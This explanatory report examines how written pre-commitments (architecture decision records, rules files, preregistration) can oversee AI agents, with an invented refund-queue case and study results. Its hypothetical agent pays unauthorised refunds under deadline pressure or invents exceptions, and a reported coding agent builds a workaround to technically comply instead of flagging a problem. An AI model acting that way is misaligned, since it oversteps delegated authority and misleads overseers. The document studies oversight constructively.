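# Written pre-commitments and decision records as a way of overseeing AI agents

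## What a written pre-commitment is and how it is meant to oversee an agent

A written pre-commitment is a decision that someone writes down before work begins, in order to limit what happens during it. The practice is much older than AI. Scientists register their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data (preregistration), savers put money where they cannot easily reach it (a commitment device), and software teams keep short dated notes of their design choices (architecture decision records). People who hand work to AI agents now use similar documents for oversight. They approve a plan, a rules file or a decision record, then let the agent work alone and expect it to follow the document.

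### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An agent, unlike a simple chatbot, is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a file editor or a payment system. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model that makes decisions, tools it uses to act, and instructions. The model chooses a tool call and receives the result in a loop until it returns a final answer, meets an error or reaches a maximum number of turns.

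Much of what an agent can do comes from its harness, the software around the model. A language model by itself only turns text into text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The harness adds these abilities. According to *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' memory, the harness assembles the model's input text, carries out the model's tool calls, and determines when to read from or write to memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses.

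When a model decides what to do, it can see only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. An agent in a loop keeps producing material that might matter for the next step, so something has to select what goes into the window. Anthropic calls that selection context engineering. Ryan Lopopolo, an OpenAI engineer whose team built a product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, writes in *Harness engineering* (2026) that anything the agent cannot access in its context while running "effectively doesn't exist". That includes decisions recorded only in a chat thread or a shared document, or held only in somebody's head.

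A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task, including its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A trajectory also doesn't show everything about the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of delegation to AI systems, describes the person who delegates as seeing traces of behaviour, which can differ from the agent's internal state.

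### Why people decide first

The obvious way to oversee an agent is runtime review, in which a person or a program inspects the agent's work while it is in progress and can still be changed. OpenAI's developer tools include one form of this. When the model proposes a sensitive tool call, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it.

The volume of work that agents do makes them hard to oversee. Lopopolo's team regularly saw single runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers slept, and came to treat human time and attention as its only truly scarce resource. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that nobody can approve every action once the chains of actions grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. Frequent approval requests also wear people out. One software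 practitioner interviewed in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that better interfaces will not remove this problem. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each reply properly, she is making every decision herself again, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If she only checks the overall pattern occasionally, she may find that the agent has been declining her students' requests for supervision, each time for a reason that seemed sound in that case. They propose setting the agent's purposes, limits and priorities before it acts, and revising them after inspecting what it did.

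Organisations already work this way with people. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, observe that institutions delegate authority by ratifying rules instead of individual actions. Ratification is the act by which someone with authority approves a written decision and so puts it in force. What the agent may then do without asking forms a region that Armesto and Kolb call a delegation envelope:

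D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of actions open to the agent. An action a lies inside the envelope D only if it meets all four conditions: it fits the task as specified (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι). The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and escalates or abstains outside it. In their example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, and must escalate anything international. The four conditions are separate because a good answer can still be unauthorised, as when the agent finds the right flight but lacks the authority to buy it.

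Writing the decision down also helps the person who makes it. Felder and colleagues describe a coding plan as serving both the agent that will carry it out and the engineer who checks it. The engineer can correct a wrong assumption before any code depends on it. Baum and colleagues add that the author also commits herself by writing the document, because she has to inspect the agent's work against what she wrote and others can hold her to it.

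### A refund queue

Suppose a company's finance director has ratified a short record that requires a named approver to sign off on refunds above 500 dollars. A manager tells an agent to clear the refund queue by evening, but some of the requests are for more than 500 dollars and the approver is away.

The agent cannot both finish the queue on time and keep to the record. It can pay the small refunds, leave the large ones and report why, or it can pay everything. The rule on large refunds is ordinary, and OpenAI's guide lists them among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. The rule also adds some runtime review to the record, because a human must decide on large refunds during the work. Baum and colleagues call such a clause an escalation trigger and treat oversight before and during the work as complements. Live review can fail because the reviewer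 misses a bad payment, while a written record can fail because the agent disregards it and the payment never reaches a reviewer.

### Advice, checked record, gate

The same sentence about refunds can bind with very different force, depending on what the company puts behind it.

At its weakest, a written pre-commitment is advice that the agent reads. The company puts the rule in the agent's instructions and does nothing else to enforce it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the harness loads a rules file as "context, not enforced configuration", and that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially where instructions are vague or in conflict. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point in terms of probability. An instruction shifts the distribution over the agent's next actions, which makes a breach less likely but doesn't block one that the agent proposes. The person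 who wrote the rule may not notice that it is only advice. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, calls the rules file a write-only channel because a rule in prose, unlike code that compiles or fails, returns no signal about whether anything will enforce it.

A record is stronger when someone checks it later. For example, each Friday an accountant compares the payments above 500 dollars with the signed approvals. A program can also make this kind of comparison. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of a test for a refund agent that passes only if the tool call was for 100 dollars or less. Such a check finds the breach after the money has gone, so its value depends on whether the company can recover the payment and whether anyone then changes the agent's set-up.

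A gate is a technical control outside the model that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model decides. In the refund case, the payment system rejects any transfer above 500 dollars that lacks the approver's credential. A control is a gate only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes enforced compliance, which meets this condition because no action runs without going through a policy checker, from voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to call the checker.

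Many rules are hard to enforce this way. Yan contrasts a ban on one named command, which a harness can match and refuse, with a ban on putting customer secrets in logs, which requires someone or something to judge what counts as a secret. The refund rule looks easy to enforce because it depends on a number and a signature, provided the gate has access to the signature.

Risk managers drew these distinctions before there were AI agents. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* separates directive controls (policies and training), detective controls (which find a breach) and preventative controls (which provide a hard stop), and rates preventative controls as the most effective and the hardest to implement. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the control standard for US federal agencies, also gives priority to prevention. Lopopolo's team moved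 toward prevention too, turning rules into code where documentation fell short.

### The chain a decision has to survive

Between the finance director's decision and the agent's payment lie six links, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Someone writes the decision clearly. It fails if "refunds above 500 dollars" leaves open whether two payments of 450 dollars for one order count as one refund.
2. Someone with authority approves it. It fails if the finance director never signs, and the record is still a draft when the agent starts.
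3. The decision reaches the agent. It fails if the record sits on a shared drive that the harness never loads.
4. The decision is still in view at the moment of choice. It fails if the agent reads the record in the morning and the harness drops it by mid-afternoon to make room for newer text.
5. The agent reads it as its author intended. It fails if the agent takes the manager's order to clear the queue as the sign-off.
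6. Someone notices a breach, or something stops it. It fails if the agent pays out 900 dollars, the payment system accepts the transfer and nobody compares payments with approvals.

The split payment reflects a general problem with rules about single actions, not just a drafting mistake. Armesto and Kolb show that steps which are each within the envelope can add up to something outside it, so these rules need a further condition on the whole sequence, covering matters such as cumulative risk and the separation of duties. The director may not have noticed the choice between a limit of 500 dollars per payment and a limit of 500 dollars per order, which differ when an order is split into several payments.

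Baum and colleagues sort the failures of oversight into specification, translation, compliance and inspection. These correspond roughly to writing the rule, getting it to the agent in usable form, the agent's conduct under it, and the check afterwards. Their list has no separate category for approval because they consider a single person who both writes the terms and has the authority to set them. In a company, the writer and the approver are often different people. Their category of compliance is a useful addition to the fifth link, since an agent may understand the rule and still pay because it gives the deadline more weight.

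An example with invented numbers shows why the last link matters so much. Suppose that each of the first five links holds in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others, and that the agent obeys the rule if it receives it intact and pays otherwise. All five links then hold in 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of cases, and the agent breaches the rule in the other 23 percent. If a gate stops nine in ten of those breaches, breaches still get through in about 2 percent of cases. Real links do not fail independently, because a vague rule is easier to misread and also harder to turn into a gate. But advice still depends on all five links, while a gate that implements a clear and approved rule works just as well when the agent has lost sight of the record or misread it.

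### What would count as constraint

Two questions about such records are how far they constrain what an agent later does and how they compare with reviewing the work while it happens. A signed record and a regular inspection schedule can look like control without changing anything, a danger that Baum and colleagues discuss as oversight theatre. The test of whether a record constrains an agent must therefore be whether the agent breaks the rule less often with the record than without it, in cases where the rule and the task conflict.

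Both halves of that test are needed. Suppose the queue holds forty requests, four of them above 500 dollars. An agent that never saw the record and paid everything would still comply in thirty-six cases, or 90 percent, so only the four large refunds can show whether the record has an effect. Even there, an agent might hold back a payment because of its training or its other instructions. If it pays three of the four without the record and one with it, the record accounts for two of the three payments it held back. The small refunds are needed to check that the agent still pays the requests it should, since an agent that paid nobody would comply with the rule but be useless.

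Baum and colleagues give a stricter test, taken from philosophical work on meaningful human control. A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behaviour. If someone lowers the limit in the record from 500 dollars to 300, an agent that tracks the limit should begin to hold refunds of 400 dollars. An agent that merely becomes more cautious whenever its instructions mention approval would do better with the record than without it, but would fail this test.

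With runtime review, a manager could stop each of the same four refunds before the money left, but would have to watch the agent all day.

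## What an architecture decision record contains and how it is ratified

Software teams have had a standard short form for written decisions since 2011, when Michael Nygard described the architecture decision record (ADR) in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, an article for the software firm Cognitect. Nygard was thinking of a developer who joins a project and finds a puzzling, unexplained design choice. Without knowing the reasons for it, the developer may keep a choice whose reasons no longer apply, or reverse it and break a requirement that nobody has tested. A coding agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one is in the same position every time.

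### Nygard's form and the MADR template

An ADR in Nygard's form covers one decision in one or two pages, on the grounds that nobody reads or updates large documents. It is a text file that the team keeps alongside its code, and it has five parts:

- The title is a number and a short noun phrase, such as "ADR 9: LDAP for Multitenant Integration".
- The context describes the technical, political and social forces behind the decision, in neutral language.
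- The decision is in full sentences that begin "We will".
- The status is "proposed", "accepted", "deprecated" or "superseded".
- The consequences include the bad ones.

A more detailed template, MADR (Markdown Architectural Decision Records), appeared in 2017. As Olaf Zimmermann (2022) explains in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled*, it has fields for the people who decided, those they consulted and those they informed. It also has sections for the options considered, the arguments for and against each, and the reason for the final choice. A Confirmation section describes how to check that the team carried out the decision, for example by a code review or an automated test.

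A team can use MADR correctly and still leave out the status, the date, the deciders and the check, which are among the parts that matter most for oversight. A model that drafts a MADR record from memory may also leave out the check. According to the website LLM-Coding, models most plausibly reproduce the format of 2018 to 2022, which had no Confirmation section.

### From proposed to superseded

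An ADR is "proposed" while people are still discussing it and "accepted", or ratified, once they agree. If the team later changes its mind, it writes a new ADR and marks the old one "superseded", with a link to the replacement. The old file stays where it is and nobody reuses its number. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, says a team should never reopen or change an accepted ADR. Together, the ADRs record which decision was in force at which time.

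That log lets a reviewer check an action against the rule that applied at the time. Suppose the finance director raises the refund limit from 500 dollars to 800 in June by editing the record. An accountant who looks in September at an unapproved refund of 700 dollars from May will see a rule that allows it. If the director adds a second dated record instead, the accountant will see that the limit in May was 500 dollars and that the refund broke it.

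But keeping old records can be a problem when the reader is an agent, which may find both the old rule and the new one and have to work out which applies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *SpecPath* by giving coding agents the same final requirements by different routes, such as a single direct statement or an old rule followed by its explicit replacement. Average success was 78.8 percent for the direct statement and 78.7 percent for the other routes. Yet of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct statement, 35 failed by at least one of the four other routes. Superseded rules may not be especially confusing, since explicit replacement accounted for failures in 8 cases, compared with 19 for plain repetition, and agents vary from run to run. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a ledger that marks each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled,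 much as the status line of an ADR does.

### ADRs in real repositories

Most of what researchers know about ADRs in practice comes from one set of 921 public GitHub repositories. In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) found that few projects use ADRs, though the number rises every year, and that most projects with ADRs follow Nygard's template. About half of the repositories contain only one to five records. Buchgeher and colleagues take this as a sign that teams tried ADRs without fully adopting them, although a small project may have few decisions worth recording.

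Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined 5,800 ADRs from the same repositories. About 63 percent of them (3,674) already had the status "accepted" or an equivalent when they were created. Santana Junior and colleagues conclude that these records bypass the deliberation that ADRs are meant to capture. Some teams may have debated the decision in a meeting before recording it. Even so, "accepted" in such a file is weak evidence that anyone with authority approved the decision, because anyone who can edit the file, including an agent, can type it. The study also found mostly small correlations between ADR practices and measures of project quality, such as code smells and the time taken to resolve issues.

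A company that relies on ratification needs evidence of it outside the record's text. For example, the finance director could approve each change to the decisions folder under her own login, with the repository set to block changes from everyone else.

### The refund rule as a full record

The refund rule from the previous section could look like this as an ADR. The details are invented, and the form combines Nygard's parts with some of MADR's and a few others.

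> **ADR 14: Approval of refunds above 500 dollars**  
> **Status:** The finance director accepted this record on 2 March 2026. It supersedes ADR 6.  
> **Owner:** The finance director owns this record and is the only person who can change it.  
> **Context:** Agents now pay most refunds. The company can absorb a mistaken refund of 50 dollars, but it cannot recall a transfer once the bank has sent it. The refund approver can review about twenty requests a day.  
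> **Scope:** This record covers every refund to a customer, by any method, whether an agent or an employee pays it. It does not cover payments to suppliers.  
> **Decision:** We will not pay a refund that takes the total refunded on an order above 500 dollars unless the refund approver has first signed an approval that names the order and the amount. This rule takes precedence over deadlines and over instructions in a task.  
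> **Options rejected:** We rejected approving every refund because the approver could not keep up, setting a limit per payment because anyone could split a large refund into small ones, and checking only after payment because we cannot recall the money.  
> **Exceptions:** If the refund approver is away, the deputy approver may sign. If both are away, the refund waits and the agent reports it. The finance director may waive the rule in writing for a named order.  
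> **Consequences:** Some customers will wait a day or two for large refunds, and the queue will not always be empty by evening.  
> **Confirmation:** Each Friday an accountant compares the week's payments with the signed approvals.

Nygard designed ADRs to explain decisions to people who might sensibly revisit them. A record meant to constrain an agent needs more than an explanation, and most of the additions here are meant to provide that constraint.

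The scope specifies which payments the rule covers, so the agent doesn't exempt store credit or hold supplier invoices. Someone who knows nothing about the case can test the condition in the decision by comparing the payments on an order with the signed approvals. The rejected options rule out the obvious workarounds. If a manager suggests paying 900 dollars in two halves, the agent can see that the director considered and rejected a limit per payment. The owner is the person to ask about cases nobody foresaw.

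Neither Nygard's form nor MADR has a section for exceptions. That makes sense for a choice of database, but a rule about payments will eventually apply when the approver is absent and an angry customer is waiting for a refund. Without an exception procedure, the agent must either break the rule or leave the refund unpaid indefinitely, and it may invent an exception of its own.

### Vague and testable wording

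Suppose the director had instead written, "Large refunds should normally have appropriate approval." Many real policies read like this. The table compares what an agent could do under each wording.

| Situation | Under the vague sentence | Under ADR 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of 520 dollars with no approval | Decide that 520 dollars is not large, and pay | Hold the refund |
| A second refund of 450 dollars on the same order | Treat it as a small refund, and pay | Hold it, because the total would be 900 dollars |
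| A refund of 900 dollars, after a manager has ordered an empty queue by evening | Take the manager's order as appropriate approval, and pay | Hold it, because only a signed approval counts |
| A refund of 900 dollars while the approver is away | Decide that the situation is not normal, and pay | Ask the deputy, or wait and report |

A cautious agent could also hold all four refunds under the vague sentence. Both courses are consistent with the wording, so the accountant could not call either one a breach. An agent can still disobey ADR 14, but the accountant will be able to tell.

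Some experimental evidence bears on the sentence about precedence. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to add a feature to a small program whose existing code all followed one pattern, and measured how often the agents used a new pattern instead. They did so in 0 of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 with a code snippet showing the new pattern, and 59 of 60 with a written rule naming the new pattern and giving it precedence over the existing code. In four open-source projects, a rule in the agents' instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

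So an agent may ignore an unwritten decision, or one it can only infer from an example, when the surrounding code contradicts it. The experiment can't show how much the precedence statement contributed, because no group of agents received the rule without it. The task itself also put no pressure on the agents to break the rule, unlike the manager's deadline in the refund case.

### How teams give ADRs to coding agents

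Most of the evidence on how ADRs work with coding agents in daily use is testimony from individual developers. The blog post *Using Architecture Decision Records (ADRs) with AI coding assistants* (2025) predicted that agents would transform the uptake of ADRs, after its author saw a former colleague use them with Claude Code. Its reason was that an ADR has enough structure to cover the key points but is still natural language, which suits a language model.

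A more detailed account, *Coding agents love decision records*, includes the instructions one developer puts in AGENTS.md, a rules file. Under these instructions, the agent must treat accepted ADRs as binding, proposed ones as non-binding context and superseded ones as history. If a task conflicts with an accepted ADR, the agent must stop and discuss which of the two should change.

The developer added explicit permission to question ADRs because agents had followed them too rigidly. In one case, an ADR still required an outdated way of handling storage. Instead of flagging the problem, the agent built an extra layer so that the new feature would technically comply. The developer also found that agents told to maintain ADRs filled them with amendments and justifications until they were hard to read, so the developer now edits accepted ADRs in place instead of superseding them, as is customary,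 and relies on the version history for the old text.

Others want to change how projects store decisions. *Lore* (2026) proposes putting the reasons for a change in the message that accompanies it, because ADRs kept as separate files go stale and miss many smaller decisions inside the code. In *PROJECTMEM*, Malo and Qiu (2026) describe a tool that keeps a permanent log of decisions, failed attempts and fixes, and can warn an agent about past failures before it edits a file. They have not yet tested whether the warnings prevent repeated failures.

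### Capturing intent before the code exists

An agent can also help write the decision. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) presents Sdlicit, a system that turns a client's brief into a statement of work, then ADRs, then detailed requirements and test scenarios. The scenarios are written in Gherkin, a structured plain-language format that testing tools can run. One for ADR 14 might read, "Given an order with 450 dollars of past refunds, when an agent requests another 450 without an approval, then the system rejects the payment." Sdlicit's design calls for an engineer to state and defend each decision before implementation begins.

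Krijgsman and colleagues compared Sdlicit with a single prompt that asked a model for the same documents. Sdlicit produced about 86 cross-references per project and took about 32 minutes, while the single prompt produced about 16 and took about one minute. More links make it easier to trace a test back to a requirement, but they don't improve the decisions. On a measure of how many requirements carried through into later documents, Sdlicit scored 54 percent and the single prompt 41 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

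Their second experiment is more relevant to oversight. They took ten ADRs from Microsoft's Semantic Kernel project and gave Sdlicit only the problem behind each one. A language model judged that four of the resulting decisions matched the team's own and that the other six were different but justifiable. A model that knows the problem will therefore often reach a different reasonable decision, which is a good argument for writing down the one the team made. The alternatives differed even more, and the judge found partial overlap in two cases and rated the other eight divergent. If a model drafts an ADR afterwards, it may list rejected options that nobody on the team considered.

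These results come from automated tests that used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The tests ran without Sdlicit's questions to the engineer, because there was no engineer to answer them. Krijgsman and colleagues leave the behaviour of coding agents to future work.

### *Specification Before Generation*

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tests whether written conditions change the code that a model produces. Dhuri wrote 50 programming tasks of the kind that banks, insurers and hospitals need, covering money, repeated requests, dates and times, and access control. Five models from five vendors did each task twice, once from the task alone and once with a fixed 267-word text, which Dhuri calls a specification frame, placed before it. The frame states what must be true of the result. For example, money must never be represented as a binary floating-point number, which cannot hold most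 cent amounts exactly, and a payment request that arrives twice must not take effect twice.

Before running anything, Dhuri registered the hypotheses and the results that would count against them. Dhuri also ruled out regenerating any output. Nine automatic checkers then searched the 500 programs for specific defects.

The frame reduced defects for all five models, and each reduction was statistically significant. The checkers found 148 defects without it and 23 with it. Of the 250 pairs of programs, 150 tied, and the version with the frame had fewer defects in 95 of the other 100. The models that did worst without the frame gained most from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 defects to 9, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 12 to 4.

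One objection is that Dhuri wrote the frame, the tasks, the checkers and the book that introduced the frame. Partly for that reason, Dhuri also ran Bandit, an existing security scanner whose makers knew nothing of the frame. It found 53 issues of medium or high severity without the frame and 11 with it. A later audit found that 16 programs had been cut off in transmission, which could hide defects in the missing code, and 14 of them were written with the frame. Leaving out the affected pairs did not change the conclusion for any model.

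Dhuri also did not test whether the programs did what the tasks asked. The study had no control text of equal length, so some of the gain may come from the longer prompt. The models answered once, without tools, so the study did not test agents at work. Most importantly for oversight, no task conflicted with the frame, for example by asking a model to use floating-point money to meet a five o'clock deadline. The study shows that short, concrete conditions can usefully fill gaps in a request, but not that models follow them under pressure.

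### The missing test of ADRs

No controlled experiment appears to have isolated the effect of ADRs on what agents do, but researchers have tested other documents. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured agents' compliance with real rules files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, with a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and those they never followed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which an architecture document made a model's code fit the intended design better, and adds that such guidance helps only if it is correct.

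*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) comes closest to testing ADRs. Six models built the same task-management service from descriptions in five formats, with three runs for each combination. At least two of the formats included ADRs that gave the reasons for the design, but all five contained those reasons in some form, so comparing them can't show what the ADRs contributed.

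The format of the description hardly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores from a language-model judge ranged only from 8.33 to 8.50 out of 10. It mattered more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, built 33 percent of the required API routes (the addresses at which the service receives requests) from ordinary prose. It built 33 percent from one of the two formats that included ADRs, 67 percent from the other, and all of them from typed interfaces, which are already code. For this model, an exact list of what to build seems to have mattered more than whether the description included ADRs.

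Canedo also ran three trials that gave Sonnet the functional requirements but no architecture. The programs scored 5.08 on average, compared with 8.42 when Sonnet had a prose description. Some gap was inevitable, because the judge scored the programs partly on how well they fit an architecture that Sonnet had never seen. These trials also removed the whole description, not just the ADRs.

A proper test would give the same refund queue and evening deadline to agents with no record, agents with only the decision sentence from ADR 14, and agents with the full record. If the full record worked better than the sentence alone, the context and rejected options would be worth including. They might help an agent with a case that the wording doesn't cover, such as a customer who splits one large refund over two orders. But they might also help the agent argue that the rule's purpose is already met.

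## What preregistration does to researchers and to AI analysts

No experiment has isolated the effect of ADRs on agents, but researchers have studied preregistration, another kind of written pre-commitment, for years. Because anyone can compare a registered plan with the published paper, there is fairly good evidence on how often scientists depart from their plans. There is weaker evidence on whether the plans change what scientists report. Similar studies of AI agents that analyse data appeared in 2026.

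### Why scientists register their plans

Researchers usually judge whether a treatment works by calculating a p-value, the probability of getting results at least as strong as theirs if the treatment did nothing. They call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. A single test of a useless treatment therefore gives a false positive about 5 percent of the time.

The risk grows quickly with the number of tests. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests, and the treatment has no effect in any of them. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

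1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. If the researcher publishes only the test that "worked", readers will see one significant result and assume the usual 5 percent risk.

P-hacking is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink, whose laboratory at Cornell published popular findings about eating, including that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often split and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

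Honest researchers can make the same mistake. *Preregistration Revolution* (2017) gives the example of a biomedical researcher who vaguely predicts that a treatment will improve health. One of five health outcomes improves, and the researcher then decides that it was the most relevant one. Hindsight bias can make this feel like the original prediction. If the five outcomes were independent and the treatment did nothing, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 23 percent.

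### What researchers lodge, and when

Researchers file their plans in online registries, which date each entry and usually make it public. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government launched in 2000, has over half a million entries, and that the Open Science Framework's general registry has more than 100,000. In 2013, the American Economic Association opened a registry for economic trials that lets researchers hide the details of an entry until a date they choose.

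A registry entry typically gives the study's main outcomes, design and sample size. Some researchers also attach a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the calculations. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025) explain in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* that such a plan can be anything from a list of regressions to a full set of instructions for every possible result. For example, a team testing whether deworming improves school attendance could commit to studying children's health if attendance doesn't rise, and attendance in the following year if it does. Few plans are this complete. One study of sleep among the urban poor had a 31-page plan that still didn't settle the method for one analysis, because the right choice depended on how participants responded to a change in the task.

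A trial can also count as preregistered when it was registered after it began. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They counted a trial as preregistered if researchers registered it before it ended, and 83 articles met that standard. Only 29 would have qualified if registration had been required before the trial began. Researchers who register partway through a trial may already have seen some of the data.

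### How often researchers depart from their plans

Most preregistered studies contain at least one departure from the plan. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, collects these rates from several fields:

| Field | Studies with at least one deviation | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, lower estimate | 59 percent | 98 studies |
| Psychology, higher estimate | 93 percent | 27 studies |
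| Neuroscience | 84 percent | 92 articles |
| Exercise trials in cancer care | 87 percent | 31 trials |
| Gambling research, undisclosed deviations only | 65 percent | 20 studies |
| Mainly clinical trials, discrepancies in outcomes only | 41 to 75 percent | 1,113 studies |

Several of these samples are small, and the rates count a trivial change the same as a new main outcome. The gambling figure is the most worrying because it covers only undisclosed deviations. To find those, a reader would have to compare the paper with the plan, by hand or with software such as RegCheck.

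Brodeur and colleagues compared the registered and reported outcomes of the 83 preregistered articles. About a third of the estimates were for outcomes that the registration did not mention. Forty articles reported only registered outcomes, 35 reported both registered and unregistered outcomes, and eight reported none of the outcomes they had registered.

They also found that 74 percent of the estimates under vague registrations concerned a registered outcome, compared with 68 percent under specific ones. This is probably because almost any result about health fits a registration of "health outcomes", while few fit "incidence of cardiac arrest". High compliance can therefore mean that the plan ruled out very little. The vague refund policy in the previous section has the same problem, since an agent could pay all four disputed refunds without clearly breaching it.

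### Whether registration changes the results

A researcher who deviates once may still follow the rest of the plan, so the deviation rates do not show that plans are useless. A better test is whether studies with plans report different results from studies without them.

The largest difference is in heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

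Preregistration plausibly reduced the number of reported successes by preventing investigators from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Almost half of the trials might therefore have reported a success if the investigators had been free to choose that measure instead.

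But this is a before-and-after comparison of a small number of trials, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute became more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had barely changed, which rules out one alternative explanation, but they say their design cannot establish cause. Brodeur and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015), which compared p-values before and after medical journals began to require registration and found no change near the usual cut-offs.

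*Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons of preregistered and ordinary publications in psychology. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44 percent of registered reports, a strict kind of preregistration, and in 96 percent of ordinary publications. Schäfer and Schwarz found 64 percent in preregistered publications and 79 percent in others, and Toth and colleagues found 48 and 66 percent, respectively.

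The three comparisons agree in direction, but the researchers in them chose whether to preregister. Those who did may be more careful anyway, or they may preregister when they test an idea they expect to fail. None of the comparisons can separate these possibilities from the effect of writing a plan.

The study by Brodeur and colleagues provides more evidence about which part of a registration might matter. They collected 15,992 test results from the 314 articles and looked for an excess just above the threshold for significance. If researchers adjust their analyses to reach significance, more results should fall just above the threshold than just below it.

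Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among results near the 5 percent threshold, those from preregistered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A detailed plan did seem to matter. Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 had one, and their share of narrowly significant results was about 10 percentage points lower than that of the 39 without one.

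The evidence that plans reduce p-hacking is weaker than it looks. Trials with plans did not differ significantly from unregistered trials, which would be surprising if plans worked. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the researchers who registered without a plan may have differed from everyone else. They describe their analysis of plans as exploratory because they had not preregistered it. The gap between trials registered with and without plans also disappeared at the 10 percent significance threshold.

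A separate estimate is more favourable to plans. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for trials with a plan, 1.67 times for unregistered trials and 2.09 times for trials registered without a plan. They warn that these associations might not last if journals made plans compulsory, presumably because some authors would then write them only as a formality.

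### Registered reports and plans that nobody reads

Most registries don't require anyone to approve a plan or check that the researchers followed it. About half of the researchers who register with the American Economic Association include a pre-analysis plan, and the association doesn't vet those plans or set a minimum standard for them.

A registered report involves much more scrutiny. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The authors submit their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. If the reviewers and the editor approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the agreed methods. After approval, the authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's permission, but they can still add exploratory analyses once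 they have the data.

The paper then goes back to the reviewers, who assess under the *Registered Reports Guidelines* whether the hypotheses are the same as in the approved version and whether the authors followed the registered procedures exactly. Unlike an ordinary lodged plan, a registered report therefore requires someone other than the author to approve the plan and check the finished work.

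A registered report also removes much of the temptation to depart from the plan. A researcher with an ordinary preregistration still has a better chance of publication if the result is significant. With a registered report, the researcher gains nothing by switching outcomes, because the journal has already accepted the paper.

Registered reports lower the share of positive results in two ways. They limit what researchers do with their data, and they guarantee that null results are published, while an ordinary study with a null result may stay unpublished. Scheel and colleagues counted published papers, so their figures can't show how much of the gap between 44 percent positive results in registered reports and 96 percent in ordinary studies comes from each. *Preregistration in practice* reports that Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effect sizes in registered reports (0.18) and ordinary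 preregistered papers (0.22), which suggests that the review stage may add little on some measures.

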